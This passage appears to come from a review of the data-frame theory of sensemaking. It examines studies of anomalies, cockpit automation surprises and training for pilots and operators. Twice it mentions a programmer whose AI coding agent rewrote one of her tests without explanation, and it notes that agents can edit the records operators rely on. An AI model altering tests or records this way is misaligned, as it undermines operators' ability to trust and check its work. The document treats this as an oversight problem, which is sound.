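Sieck and colleagues took the idea for the bus study from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who had studied what people do when an experiment contradicts their hypothesis. Dunbar's work is in some ways better evidence for the theory than the Army's studies, because everyone in his experiments ran into an anomaly and he could record what they did next.

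In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, Dunbar (1989) gave 20 undergraduates a simulated laboratory on a computer. He first taught them about activation, in which one gene switches another on. Then he asked them to find out how three genes, I, O and P, control the production of an enzyme that bacteria use to digest lactose. The students could remove a gene, change the amount of lactose and see how much enzyme the bacteria made. All of them began by looking for a gene that switches production on. Removing such a gene should have stopped production.

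No removal did. The I and O genes work by inhibition, holding production back until lactose arrives. When a student removed either of them, the bacteria made a large amount of enzyme. The P gene had no effect.

Six students kept looking for an activator, but they now accepted a gene whose removal left only a little enzyme, where before they had required one whose removal left none. This led them to choose P as the activator, although each of them had run at least one experiment that disproved this. Another seven searched through more combinations for the result they wanted and eventually gave up. The last seven set themselves a new goal, to find out why the strange results had occurred. Five of them discovered inhibition, which no student in the other two groups did.

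The students who settled on P also had a frame that affected which data they collected. None of them tried the experiment with no lactose, because it seemed pointless when they were looking for activation. That experiment would have given them a strong clue, since bacteria without the I or O gene make the enzyme even when there is no lactose to digest.

The students had chosen their own goals, so perhaps the abler ones chose the better goal. Dunbar therefore ran a second study with 20 more students and changed the genetics so that P really was an activator. The students could now reach their original goal, and 19 of them did. Fourteen also discovered that I and O work by inhibition, compared with five in the first study. Most of the 14 found the activator first and then explained the remaining results. The change in genetics may also have helped by letting the students compare a real activator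 with two genes that behave differently.

Dunbar concluded that people clung to a hypothesis because of their goals, not because of the hypothesis itself. This is awkward for the data-frame theory, because if holding a frame were the main obstacle, finding a real activator should have made students more attached to activation. Instead, it left them free to look at something else. In the model, revised goals are among the results of reframing, but Dunbar's students changed their goal before they found the new explanation.

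Professional scientists seem to make this change more readily. For *How scientists think*, Dunbar spent a year recording meetings at four leading molecular biology laboratories. He and Lisa Baker analysed four meetings from one of them and found 18 unexpected results and 22 expected ones. Ten of the 18 contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those ten led to new hypotheses. The group had 176 exchanges about unexpected results and 23 about expected ones. The scientists did ignore some anomalies, mainly when a project had just begun and the result cast doubt on only a minor assumption about how to get the experiment to work.

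Experience can also lead people to doubt a frame too much. Sieck and colleagues note that, in Dunbar's laboratory research, very experienced scientists sometimes threw out good data that confirmed their hypotheses. So the theory needs to predict when people will defend a frame, question it, or doubt it too much. At present it mostly describes these possibilities.

### Can a sentence make people question a frame?

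The most direct later tests come from Betsy Lehman, whose dissertation at Michigan Technological University contains seven studies of how people question a frame. In *The Question of Questioning*, Lehman (2024) used counterfactual thinking, or imagining that part of a situation had been different. In one study, she asked people for several explanations of ambiguous events to see whether they would question their first idea without further help. Lehman reports in *Projects & Publications*, her own summary of the research, that they rarely did.

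She then tried three kinds of prompt. Asking people to list what could have been different about the situation had no effect. A "What if?" sentence with a blank to fill in worked, and a complete sentence to read worked best.

In *Questioning in sensemaking*, Lehman and Veinott (2023) tested the complete sentence on 125 undergraduates. In one of the four stories, you usually eat lunch alone at the same burger restaurant. One day you try a new restaurant with colleagues, and the next day you are ill. The students divided 100 points among three explanations: food poisoning, an illness caught from a colleague, and a flare-up of a chronic condition. About half then read a "What if?" sentence about falling ill even without visiting the new restaurant. The others read a question about a presentation they were going to miss. Then everyone divided the points again.

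Across the four stories, students who read the "What if?" sentence took an average of 25 points away from the leading explanation, while the others took away about five. Lehman also repeated the result. But besides asking students to think again, the sentence suggests that the restaurant may have had nothing to do with the illness, and some students may have followed that suggestion. The third explanation also gained points (nine, compared with two in the other group), which suggests that students weren't only moving towards the explanation the sentence favoured. However, they could still have been following the suggestion, because it supports both of the other explanations.

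The stories also had no correct answer, so although the students became less attached to their first explanation, the study couldn't show whether they became more accurate. A hiring experiment has a similar limitation. People who read a "What if?" sentence about a candidate they had rejected were more likely to question their decision. Lehman had hoped this might reduce gender bias, but the participants showed none to begin with, so the experiment couldn't test that.

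Two smaller studies suggest why it helps to supply the sentence. In *Easy Does It* (Lehman and Veinott, 2022), the strongest link was between questioning a frame and how easily people could think of explanations. In *Changing Perspectives*, an exploratory study of 80 people, participants were more likely to question their first view of a situation when they could easily imagine it turning out differently, apparently because other explanations came to mind. Both results are correlations, but they fit the failure of the listing exercise, which asked people to find what could have been different but left them to think of another explanation by themselves.

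These studies support the theory less than they may seem to. According to the data-frame theory, people question a frame when data don't fit it. The students Lehman and Veinott tested received a sentence that made another explanation easier to imagine, but no new data. The finding is useful because it adds a trigger for questioning that the theory barely covers. But a psychologist could have predicted it without the idea of frames, so it doesn't favour this theory over its rivals.

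### Criticisms of the theory

Attfield and colleagues are sympathetic to the theory and want to improve it. Besides their complaint that "frame" covers both general knowledge and a picture of one situation, they argue that the theory makes it sound as if people apply one frame at a time. They describe a military training exercise in which an analyst had to identify enemy units from intercepted radio messages. The analyst used one table to find out which radios could have sent a message, another to interpret the call signs, and a chart of the enemy's command structure. All of these guided the interpretation, and none was enough alone. *Collaborative sense-making during simulated intelligence analysis exercises*, by Baber, Attfield and colleagues, likewise describes groups of analysts who explored several frames in parallel.

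A defender of the theory could reply that people can compare frames and can combine fragments of knowledge into one frame, so the analyst's tables might be fragments. Attfield and colleagues accept that the theory isn't committed to one frame at a time. But this reply makes the theory harder to test. If researchers can count the same three documents as three frames or as parts of one, they have no firm way to tell whether someone has replaced a frame or only added to it.

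Another criticism is that the theory includes little about values and goals. In Dunbar's second study, the goal seemed to determine whether people looked for a new explanation at all. Defenders of the theory can reply that frames include plans and that reframing can change a person's goals, but this reply is weak given Dunbar's result.

Attfield and colleagues also object that the theory can be read as describing only one person's thinking. In the radio exercise, some people intercepted messages, others worked out where they came from, and the analyst combined the results and sent back requests for what to look for next. The frame was partly on paper and partly spread among the team. This objection limits the theory's scope more than it challenges the theory itself.

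### What would count against it?

The list of six activities is almost impossible to refute as it stands, because a researcher can fit nearly anything a person does into it. Someone who changes their mind after an anomaly has reframed, someone who doesn't has preserved the frame, and someone who hesitates is questioning the frame or comparing it with another.

Some of the theory's individual claims are easier to test. The most important is that frames affect which data people pick out. Researchers could give two groups different opening reports about the same event, then let them choose what to look at next from the same set of documents. If both groups chose the same documents, that would count against the claim. Dunbar's study offers some support for the claim, because students who were determined to find an activator skipped an informative experiment. But Dunbar didn't assign the students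 their frames, and he attributed their behavior to their goals.

The claim about anchors predicts that people who receive the same facts in a different order will sometimes end up with different stories, because different facts called up their first frame. If order never made a difference, the theory would be wrong about anchors. But a difference would not prove the theory right, since people might also give early facts more weight because they remember them better or have stopped paying attention by the end.

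A more distinctive prediction is that a person who reframes may recover facts they had thrown out and see others in a new way. Researchers could test this by asking people which facts matter, both before and after they change their explanation. If people regularly changed their explanation but judged the facts exactly as before, reframing would not be the process that Klein's team describes. A simpler account, in which people add up the evidence and switch when the total favours another explanation, would then explain the results just as well.

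To test whether the six activities are distinct, researchers who had no part in developing the theory could give independent coders new transcripts and written rules for telling the activities apart. The transcripts would need to come from people who had met real anomalies, unlike the transcripts in the Army's reanalysis. If the coders still couldn't separate the activities reliably, the list might remain a useful vocabulary for discussing cases, but there would be little reason to believe that it names six different things people do.

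## What happens when automation surprises its operator?

Airline pilots often encounter real anomalies, some of which come from automated agents. On a modern airliner, the autopilot steers, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the pilots mostly supervise.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, interviewed 20 airline pilots about times when something surprised them on a flight. The pilots averaged almost 11,000 flying hours, and 14 of them were instructors or examiners. The researchers used the data-frame theory to analyse the 48 cases they collected, and found nine kinds of difficulty in reframing.

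| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing noticeable signals the problem | A crew believes the autopilot is flying after it has switched off |
| A disturbance builds up unnoticed | Turbulence pushes the aircraft off its altitude faster than the autopilot corrects |
| The data conflict | A warning reports an airspeed discrepancy, but the indicators agree |
| The crew gets stuck in one interpretation | A crew takes a fuel imbalance for a leak |
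| The situation changes within seconds | A captain presses the wrong button and the aircraft climbs |
| The crew doesn't know the system well enough | A warning sounds although the aircraft is exactly on its calculated path |
| Goals compete | In turbulence, a captain loses track of whether he is the one flying |
| The crew has to decide under uncertainty | The autopilot keeps switching off and nobody knows why |
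| People disagree about roles or actions | Four pilots and a technician debate how to land with a faulty nose wheel |

The pilots most often reported conflicting data or too much data. Not every case is an automation surprise, since a nose wheel can jam on any aircraft.

### The fuel leak that wasn't there

In the fuel case, the aircraft was cruising and the captain had gone to the toilet when a fuel imbalance warning appeared. The first officer compared the tanks in the two wings and found a difference of 600 kg. Until then the frame had been an ordinary flight, and the warning made the first officer *question* it. After a very short search for a new frame, the first officer decided that fuel was leaking and took out the leak checklist.

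When the captain came back, the first officer presented the problem as a leak, and soon both were convinced. They *elaborated* the frame by looking for evidence of a leak as they worked through the checklist. The checklist included steps for ruling out other causes of an imbalance, but the crew *preserved* their frame and continued until they reached the instruction to shut down an engine. The engine was healthy, and the fault was a damaged cross-feed valve, the part that lets fuel from one side of the aircraft reach the engine on the other.

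One tank was low, but the other still held as much fuel as before take-off. A leak could explain the low tank, but not why the engines had used nothing from the full one, so the full tank could have helped the crew tell the two explanations apart. Rankin and colleagues write that the crew never noticed this because of the shutdown. Presumably a full tank no longer looked odd once an engine had stopped burning fuel. If so, acting on the wrong frame had hidden an anomaly that might have shown the crew that the frame was wrong.

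The warning in this case was correct, and no automated agent misbehaved. One pilot complained in the interviews that checklists "encourage you to keep moving, not to understand the problem". The complaint is only partly fair here, because this checklist did ask about other causes, but the crew treated those questions as steps toward fixing a leak.

### Regaining control without an explanation

The crew in the airspeed case never found a satisfactory explanation. They were descending early in the morning after a long flight when a warning indicated that the airspeed sensors disagreed. They *questioned* whether their instruments were working and compared the indicators, which all showed the same speed. They concluded that the warning was a system malfunction, which let them *preserve* the frame of a normal descent.

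Then another message reported a failure in the warning system for wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew questioned their frame again and began to *seek* a new one, but could not find one that fitted all the symptoms. No checklist covered the situation, and the captain recalled that "there was no common sense in the whole system". The autothrottle then unexpectedly increased power, and the aircraft started to climb. After three to four minutes of confusion, the captain *abandoned the search*, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and flew by hand.

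Rankin and colleagues extend the theory's list of activities to include abandoning the search. In their analysis, the captain *switched* to a frame that pilots know well, flying manually. The captain could then decide what to do next by seeing how the aircraft responded to the controls, without having to explain the warnings.

An operator can therefore regain control without understanding the fault. The crew removed the part of the system they could not predict and switched from trying to explain it to flying the aircraft. Like Dunbar's students, they changed their goal before they had a new explanation. Ruth, the programmer whose coding agent rewrote a test, could likewise restore the old test before she knew why the agent had changed it.

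Switching off the automation also caused problems. The selected altitude disappeared from the panel and neither pilot could remember it, so they had to ask air traffic control. They also flew with almost no guidance on their displays until they picked up the signal from the runway's landing system. They felt lucky that the weather was good.

Sometimes the sensible response is to turn back. At the start of a long night flight, another crew found that their autopilot switched off about five seconds after each attempt to engage it. The pilot checked the circuit breakers and found nothing wrong. The crew returned to the airport rather than fly all night by hand with an unexplained fault. The pilot later learned that a faulty sensor had probably kept the system in the mode it uses on the ground.

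Manual flight is a familiar frame, but taking over by hand can also make matters worse if it doesn't suit the situation. Some of the pilots thought it was often better to let the automation deal with a brief disturbance, and one rule of thumb was to "sit on your hands" and assess the situation first. Rankin and colleagues contrast two in-flight upsets. Investigators praised the Qantas crew who took manual control after a system fault, but they listed manual intervention as a possible contributing factor when an Air Canada aircraft hit another aircraft's wake.

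### Too little time, or nothing to notice

Some surprises leave no time for a search and require what Rankin and colleagues call *rapid frame-switching*, their second addition to the theory. For example, a captain new to an aircraft type wanted to disconnect the autothrottle during an approach, but pressed the nearby button for a go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. The automation worked as designed, applying full power and raising the nose by 30 degrees.

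The first officer, who was supervising the captain, described having to switch from picturing an approach to picturing an automatic go-around, and then a manual go-around. By the time the captain had disconnected everything, the aircraft had gained 600 to 700 feet and 30 to 40 knots. The first officer helped by naming the button the captain had hit, which gave the captain an anchor for the right frame. Both pilots knew what a go-around was, but they needed a few seconds to realise they were in one, while the aircraft accelerated.

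In other cases the operator has no anomaly to notice. One crew forgot to switch on the second of their two autopilots before landing. When they had to abandon the landing and go around, the first autopilot disconnected, as a single autopilot does on this aircraft. The nose rose as they expected, but only because the autopilot had earlier adjusted the trim, a setting that holds the nose up or down. For a while nobody was flying the aircraft. The nose would have risen whether or not the autopilot was flying, so the crew kept the false frame that it was, with no contrary data to explain away. The theory describes preserving a frame mainly as a response to contrary data, but people can also preserve a wrong frame because the contrary data haven't appeared yet.

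These cases are recollections, and Rankin and colleagues treat them as approximate accounts from which to form hypotheses. Because they analysed the interviews using the theory's own categories, finding questioning and preserving is weak support for the theory. The two activities they had to add are more informative, because the original categories did not describe them well.

### How often does automation surprise pilots?

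Most automation surprises end harmlessly. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. A pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less experience, in more complex flight control modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

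In a typical example, a pilot programmed a new approach while already flying one, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. The survey relied on volunteers' memories, so the true rate of surprises could be higher or lower. It also missed any surprise that a pilot forgot or never noticed.

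### Too much trust, or too little understanding?

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses answers from the same survey to compare two explanations. The first, a model of individual cognition that Parasuraman and Manzey published in 2010, holds that people who have had no trouble with a system come to trust it too much, pay less attention to it, and miss signs that something is wrong. The second is the sensemaking model of Rankin and colleagues, in which pilots see the situation through a frame until the mismatch with what they observe becomes too large. On this view, the main problem is that pilots don't know enough about how the automation behaves in their situation.

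De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions from the models. Up to 180 pilots had answered each of the relevant survey questions about their most recent automation surprise.

| Question | Individual-cognition model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust fall afterwards? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, 9% a large fall |
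| Who notices the surprise? | An alerting system or a colleague | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves |
| What causes it? | Too much trust and poor situation awareness | Too little knowledge of the automation | 63% malfunction, 24% wrong input, 21% too much trust, 19% lack of knowledge, 14% poor situation awareness |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the data fit the sensemaking model well. But the survey was not designed to test the two models, and none of the three comparisons clearly distinguishes between them.

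The prediction about trust barely tests the sensemaking model, because "not necessarily" is compatible with almost any result. The rival model's prediction is only that one bad experience *may* reduce trust considerably, and 41 per cent of the pilots did report some loss of trust.

The answers about who noticed are also hard to interpret. The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours surprises they had noticed for themselves. A pilot who never noticed an event because of overtrust could not have reported it.

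The answers about causes are the least convincing. Nearly two-thirds of the pilots blamed a system malfunction, which neither model predicted. De Boer and Dekker treat these answers as signs of a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are so reliable that real malfunctions are unlikely. They may be right, since a pilot who misunderstands a system could easily think it is broken. But nobody checked what had happened on these flights, and the pilots could have chosen "lack of knowledge" if they thought that was the cause.

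The published percentages also make overtrust look rarer than it was. De Boer and Dekker give 12 per cent for overtrust and 8 per cent for poor situation awareness, but these are shares of the 315 reasons pilots gave, and pilots could give several. As shares of the 180 surprises, they become the 21 and 14 per cent in the table. The malfunction figure must already be a share of surprises, and the figure for lack of knowledge appears to be as well. If so, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When asked about surprises in general, they rated lack of knowledge slightly higher, at an average of 3.1 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.9 for overtrust.

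Both explanations can also be true of the same event. A pilot who believes that the autopilot always holds its altitude has a frame that gives little reason to check the altitude. The survey is better evidence of how often surprises happen than of which model explains them.

### Surprise, startle and stress

Even pilots who know how to handle a situation may fail to do so in the first few seconds. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, explain this by separating surprise from startle. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people observe and what they expect. Startle is a rapid physical and emotional reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Thunder can startle a pilot even during a forecast storm, when it isn't much of a surprise. A slow, puzzling change in altitude can cause surprise alone.

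In this model, a surprised pilot has to adapt the current frame or replace it, and both take deliberate thought. Startle can set off acute stress, which makes that thinking harder. Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, proposes that stress draws attention towards whatever stands out and takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Stress may also push people from analysis towards intuition. According to a passage quoted in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*, pilots may then adopt a frame that comes easily to mind because of a recent experience, even though it fits only partly. If they lose their old frame and find no other, they have nothing to guide what they look at or do.

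In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues tested the effect of surprise in a moving flight simulator. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Pilots recover mainly by pushing the nose down. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once after a warning and once by surprise, and half had the surprise first.

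To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that the next part of the experiment was about sensory illusions, and asked them to climb at a landmark and notice how the climb felt. Just before the landmark, they asked each pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale placed low in the cockpit, away from the flight displays. Then a strong tailwind and a hidden change of trim put the aircraft into a stall.

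| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down for long enough, without pulling up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When surprised, 14 pilots completed fewer of these steps and none completed more. Their average time to respond rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. All of them still recovered without losing a dangerous amount of height.

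The pilots had practised the procedure minutes earlier, so they had already learned it. One said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch", which sounds very much like reframing. But he had also been looking away from his displays, which could explain some of the delay. The pilots' ratings of how far they had known at once what to do differed little between the two conditions, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The experiment shows that surprise disrupts a practised procedure, but it gives only indirect evidence that reframing is the reason.

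The experiment also could not test the part of the model about stress, because the pilots reported similar anxiety in both conditions and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in each. They did feel more startled in the surprise condition.

Two of Landman's other experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, give better evidence that a frame can change what people see. She misled participants about which way the aircraft was tilting and then asked them to level it. Some misread the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the tilt, and steered the wrong way. They did so too quickly for stress to have overwhelmed them. Some took a long time to correct the mistake, although the right information was in front of them.

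More recent evidence supports the claim about startle better than the claim about surprise. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight short simulator scenarios, with events such as an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall alarm. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. They answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect of its own.

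If the model is right about how much mental effort reframing takes, the more surprised pilots should also have answered more slowly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the events may have been too simple to need much reframing. A pilot whose main display goes black can see at once what has happened and look at the backup. In addition, the number task measured the pilots' spare attention, not whether they had understood the event. An experiment with a fault as puzzling as the one in the airspeed case would be a better test.

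### Pilots and automation as one system

After the first few minutes, a crew must still manage the rest of the flight with whatever automation works. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues studied how crews do this, using simulator experiments from a European project that ran between 2012 and 2015. They treated the two pilots and the automation as a *joint cognitive system*, which means they looked at how well the combination controlled the flight rather than judging the pilots and the machine separately.

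In their model, this joint system controls a flight on four layers at once. It sets goals, such as which airport to land at, plans how to reach them, carries out tasks such as selecting a new speed, and makes the small corrections that keep the aircraft on course. Pilots and automation can divide the work on these layers in different ways. If a captain disconnects the autopilot, for example, a pilot has to make the small corrections and may have less attention left for choosing an airport.

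In one experiment, crews took off from Amsterdam in a simulated Airbus A330. The oil in one engine overheated, and then lightning struck. After that, the autothrottle worked only in certain modes, a fault the researchers had invented and no manual described. Meanwhile, a storm was approaching Amsterdam. Woltjer and colleagues compared nine crews, whom aviation experts had rated on how well they thought ahead.

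The four crews with the highest ratings collected information about other airports early and landed in Brussels. The other five either became absorbed in the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, or quickly chose Amsterdam without considering alternatives. Four of them landed in Amsterdam, and the fifth went to Brussels after two failed attempts. The bad weather came as a further surprise to crews who had put off the decision until they were close to Amsterdam. Woltjer and colleagues conclude that the higher-rated crews did better because they reframed quickly and returned to the bigger picture.

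The ratings don't independently support this conclusion, because the six things the experts looked for included checking the weather at nearby airports and avoiding a landing at Amsterdam. A crew that did both was bound to receive a better rating. The study shows in detail how crews with the same faults ended up in different situations, but nine crews are too few to establish how much early reframing helped.

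The other experiment suggests that crews need to move back and forth between understanding and action. In a simulated Boeing 747, birds destroyed one engine and damaged two others. One crew discussed the engines at length but did little, and took 29 per cent of the actions the experts wanted to see. Another acted at once with little evaluation and took 14 per cent. The best crew alternated between evaluating and acting, then reviewed what they had done, and took 71 per cent. For this analysis, Woltjer and colleagues picked nine of the 12 crews from the top and bottom of the ratings, which makes the contrast look sharper than it would across all the crews.

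The autopilot in this scenario had also stopped following the selected heading. Two crews disconnected it and never considered using it again. A third crew was already flying by hand when the fault occurred and didn't encounter it in the same way. This crew later switched the autopilot on to reduce their workload and checked how well it was working. A crew that gives up on explaining a fault can still run a check like this, and may regain some of the automation's help.

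## Can training and colleagues help an operator reframe?

Operators had to reframe long before machines could offer explanations, and they relied on training, colleagues and documents to do it. An automated agent's explanation is worth having only if it adds to that help, so it matters how well that help works.

### Practising with unexpected faults

Airline pilots often practise for faults they know are coming. Landman suspected that this teaches them a response without teaching them to recognise when they need it, and tested an alternative with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. If one engine fails, the uneven thrust makes the aircraft turn and roll, and the pilot has to counter this with the rudder and the ailerons on the wings. Below about 80 knots, these controls may no longer be effective enough.

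All the pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated one kind of fault before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail. They met the faults in a mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side affected, and learned what each fault was only after their first attempt. They generally took longer to identify the faults during practice.

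In the main test, the right engine lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each fault separately, but nobody had shown them how to land afterwards. They had to realise that they could lose control if they slowed down to land, and they had to either keep their speed up or use very little power.

| Result in the test | Varied, unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
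|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight spent using uneven throttle to steady the aircraft | 46% | 18% |
| How easy the faults were to understand (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| How surprising the faults were (out of 5) | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Four of the pilots whose practice had been predictable lost control in the air. Three pilots in this group added power when the ailerons stopped working, which made the uneven thrust worse.

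This is a very large effect for half an hour's practice, but it didn't extend to every surprise. In another test, the airspeed indicator showed a false loss of speed after take-off. The pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pilots with varied practice didn't find the fault any easier to understand. Landman included this test mainly to check that the two groups were comparable, and it involved so few pilots that it could have missed a modest benefit. The results show that pilots applied what they had learned about uneven thrust to a new situation, but not that they became better at reframing in general.

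The experiment also can't separate the effects of surprise, variety and mixed order. The varied group practised changing speed with a fault, which was directly relevant to the landing. Because the test came soon after the practice, nobody knows how long the advantage would last.

### Teaching a method for any surprise

Operators can't practise every fault, so a method that worked for any surprise would be more useful. Landman tested a checklist with four steps: relax, call out the basic flight data, outline the problem, and make a plan. Twelve pilots trained with the checklist and 12 trained without it. In four startling scenarios, the pilots with the checklist were better at planning ahead and making decisions, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too early. An airline tried a simpler method, in which a pilot who feels overwhelmed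 slowly turns from the side window, past the instruments, to face the other pilot. Very few pilots used it in the simulator session afterwards.

The European project that ran the simulated lightning-strike flights produced a more ambitious method. Mohrmann and Field tested it with a similar scenario in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (2017, revised 2026). Crews first steady the aircraft, deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan, which gives them time. Then they identify the situation, act, and plan further ahead, repeating these three steps as they learn more.

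Three crews had no training in the method. Seven had a two-hour training session, a practice flight and a reference card. Another four had the same training plus a display that showed how the faults affected the risks in each phase of the flight. Mohrmann and Field scored each crew against a list of 30 desirable decisions and actions. The untrained crews and the crews with training alone both averaged 65 per cent, while those with the display averaged 74 per cent. With so few crews, the differences between the groups were not statistically clear.

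The training was meant to shift the crews' time from immediate problems to identifying the situation and planning ahead. Instead, crews with training alone spent about three minutes longer on immediate threats than untrained crews. This difference may be small, because Mohrmann and Field counted any isolated remark or action as three minutes of activity. There was also weak evidence that the untrained crews spent more time identifying the situation.

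Crews with the display spent about 20 minutes longer on appropriate actions, and 19 minutes longer on long-term planning, than crews with training alone. These differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for crews doing several things at once. The display may not have caused the differences in any case, because it was available only in the German simulator. The study also used a Dutch simulator, with a different aircraft type and research team.

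Mohrmann and Field then checked whether, across all 14 crews, those who behaved as the method recommends performed better. Sixteen correlations were statistically significant at the usual threshold. For example, crews who spent more time on short-term planning tended to manage their route worse, while those who moved more between identifying, acting and planning ahead tended to manage it better. Crews who spent more time on long-term planning also tended to have higher overall scores.

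None of the 16 correlations remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study compared 43 measures of behaviour with five of performance, and about 11 of those 215 comparisons would pass the significance threshold by chance even if behaviour made no difference. Several of the 16 also involve the same behaviour measured in slightly different ways. The correlations may be a good reason to run a larger study, as Mohrmann and Field suggest, but they are not evidence that the method works.

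Most of the trained crews remembered the method only partway through the flight. Some then went back over steps they had already taken, which may be why they spent longer on immediate threats. A method for handling surprise is of little use if people forget it when they are surprised, and a few hours of training were evidently not enough to prevent this.

### When someone else interrupts

A colleague can help when the operator has forgotten the training. *The social forming of professionals’ adaptive performance* (Kaffka, van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2024) adds two ideas from organisational research to the data-frame theory. *Sensedemanding* means asking other people for an account of what is going on, or checking one's own account against theirs. *Sensebreaking* means disrupting someone's existing account by rejecting it, drawing their attention to something else, or challenging an assumption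 behind it.

Sensedemanding and sensebreaking could both have helped the airline crew who mistook a fuel imbalance for a leak. The captain could have asked why the first officer thought fuel was leaking, which is sensedemanding. Pointing out that the other tank was still full would have been sensebreaking.

Kaffka and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals and observed a shift in a Dutch intensive care unit, where a baby with a rare genetic condition was waiting for throat surgery. As a doctor and a nurse disconnected the baby's equipment, the doctor noticed that something was still attached. The nurse pointed to a tube and asked whether the doctor wanted to leave it in place. Her question directed the doctor's attention to the relevant tube without either of them having to explain the whole situation.

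Redirecting someone can also protect a frame. In another exchange, the father was changing the baby's nappy with the nurse when he said that his daughter was getting more than 400 of a pain medication, and that 100 to 200 was normal for an adult. "Oh - I didn't know that," said the nurse. "Normally that is..." She broke off and told him how important he and the mother were to the baby. A little later she asked whether they were going to have lunch, and the parents left to eat.

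Kaffka and colleagues present this as skilful, because the nurse noticed that the father was worried and took his mind off it. But he had also told her about an anomaly, and in their account nobody checks the dose. The dose may well have been right for this baby, but the nurse's question about lunch ended the conversation about a possible error. Researchers who study how people help each other reframe should therefore also ask whether the new frame is any better.

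This study can't show whether training or colleagues help an operator reframe. Kaffka et al. sorted what people said into the categories of their own model, and did not compare how well people did with and without a colleague's interruption. The study does give useful names to things colleagues do.

NASA researchers came closer to measuring this. In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021) paired each of 19 first officers with a captain who was secretly working with the researchers. The captain made deliberate mistakes, such as choosing the wrong autopilot mode or asking for more flap while the aircraft was flying too fast, and did little to correct them unless the first officer spoke up. There were 15 problems in all, and the first officers dealt successfully with 68 per cent of them. So even a colleague whose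 job is to monitor the flight may miss a problem or respond too late.

Halfway through the study, the first officers took a one-hour course that taught monitoring as a form of sensemaking. They learned to decide what they most needed to know, find the evidence, work out what to do, and tell the other pilot. Their average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23 out of 4. Thirteen improved and five got worse, and the group didn't solve problems any faster.

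Billman and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the course, so the improvement could have come from practice in the simulator or from getting used to an unhelpful captain. The improvement also differed between the two sets of problems. On one set, pilots who worked on the problems before the course averaged 2.51, and those who worked on them afterwards averaged 3.28. On the other set, the averages were almost the same, at 3.17 and 3.19.

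### Frames on paper and on screens

Colleagues can challenge a frame more easily if they can see it. Attfield et al. therefore propose a version of the data-frame theory based on *distributed cognition*, the idea that thinking can be spread across a group of people and their tools. In this version, frames, data, goals and possible plans can be in notes, forms and displays as well as in people's heads.

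A crime-scene examiner fills in a form that has spaces for different kinds of evidence. Attfield and colleagues argue that "the report is the frame", not just a support for one in the examiner's mind, and that filling in a space elaborates it. In the military radio exercise, the analyst crossed out the rows of a printed table that didn't fit an intercepted message. If a message used a frequency that wasn't in the table, anyone at the desk could see the anomaly. The table also held knowledge that other people had built up over years, so the analyst didn't have to remember it.

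A written frame can mislead a whole team, however, as the fuel leak checklist did once the crew had chosen it. People can also pass on a frame when they should pass on data. Crime-scene examiners try to avoid this by collecting evidence without speculating about who committed the crime, so that their guesses don't influence investigators. The captain might have thought of an explanation other than a leak if the first officer had passed on only the readings from the two tanks.

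Attfield and colleagues based their model on case studies and did not test whether teams reframe more successfully when their frames are written down. The model is most useful for working out where a frame is stored and who can change it. This matters with automated agents because they can edit some of the records that operators rely on. A printed radio table stays the same until a person alters it, but Ruth's coding agent rewrote her test, which was also a written record of how her shop should behave. An operator who relies on such records needs to know which ones the agent can edit, and to keep a copy of the important ones where the agent can't change them.

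### When the agent changes

Training gives people a stock of frames based on past experience. The pilots with varied practice could rely on theirs because uneven thrust affects an aircraft the same way every time. But a software agent may behave differently after an update, and its operator may not know what has changed.

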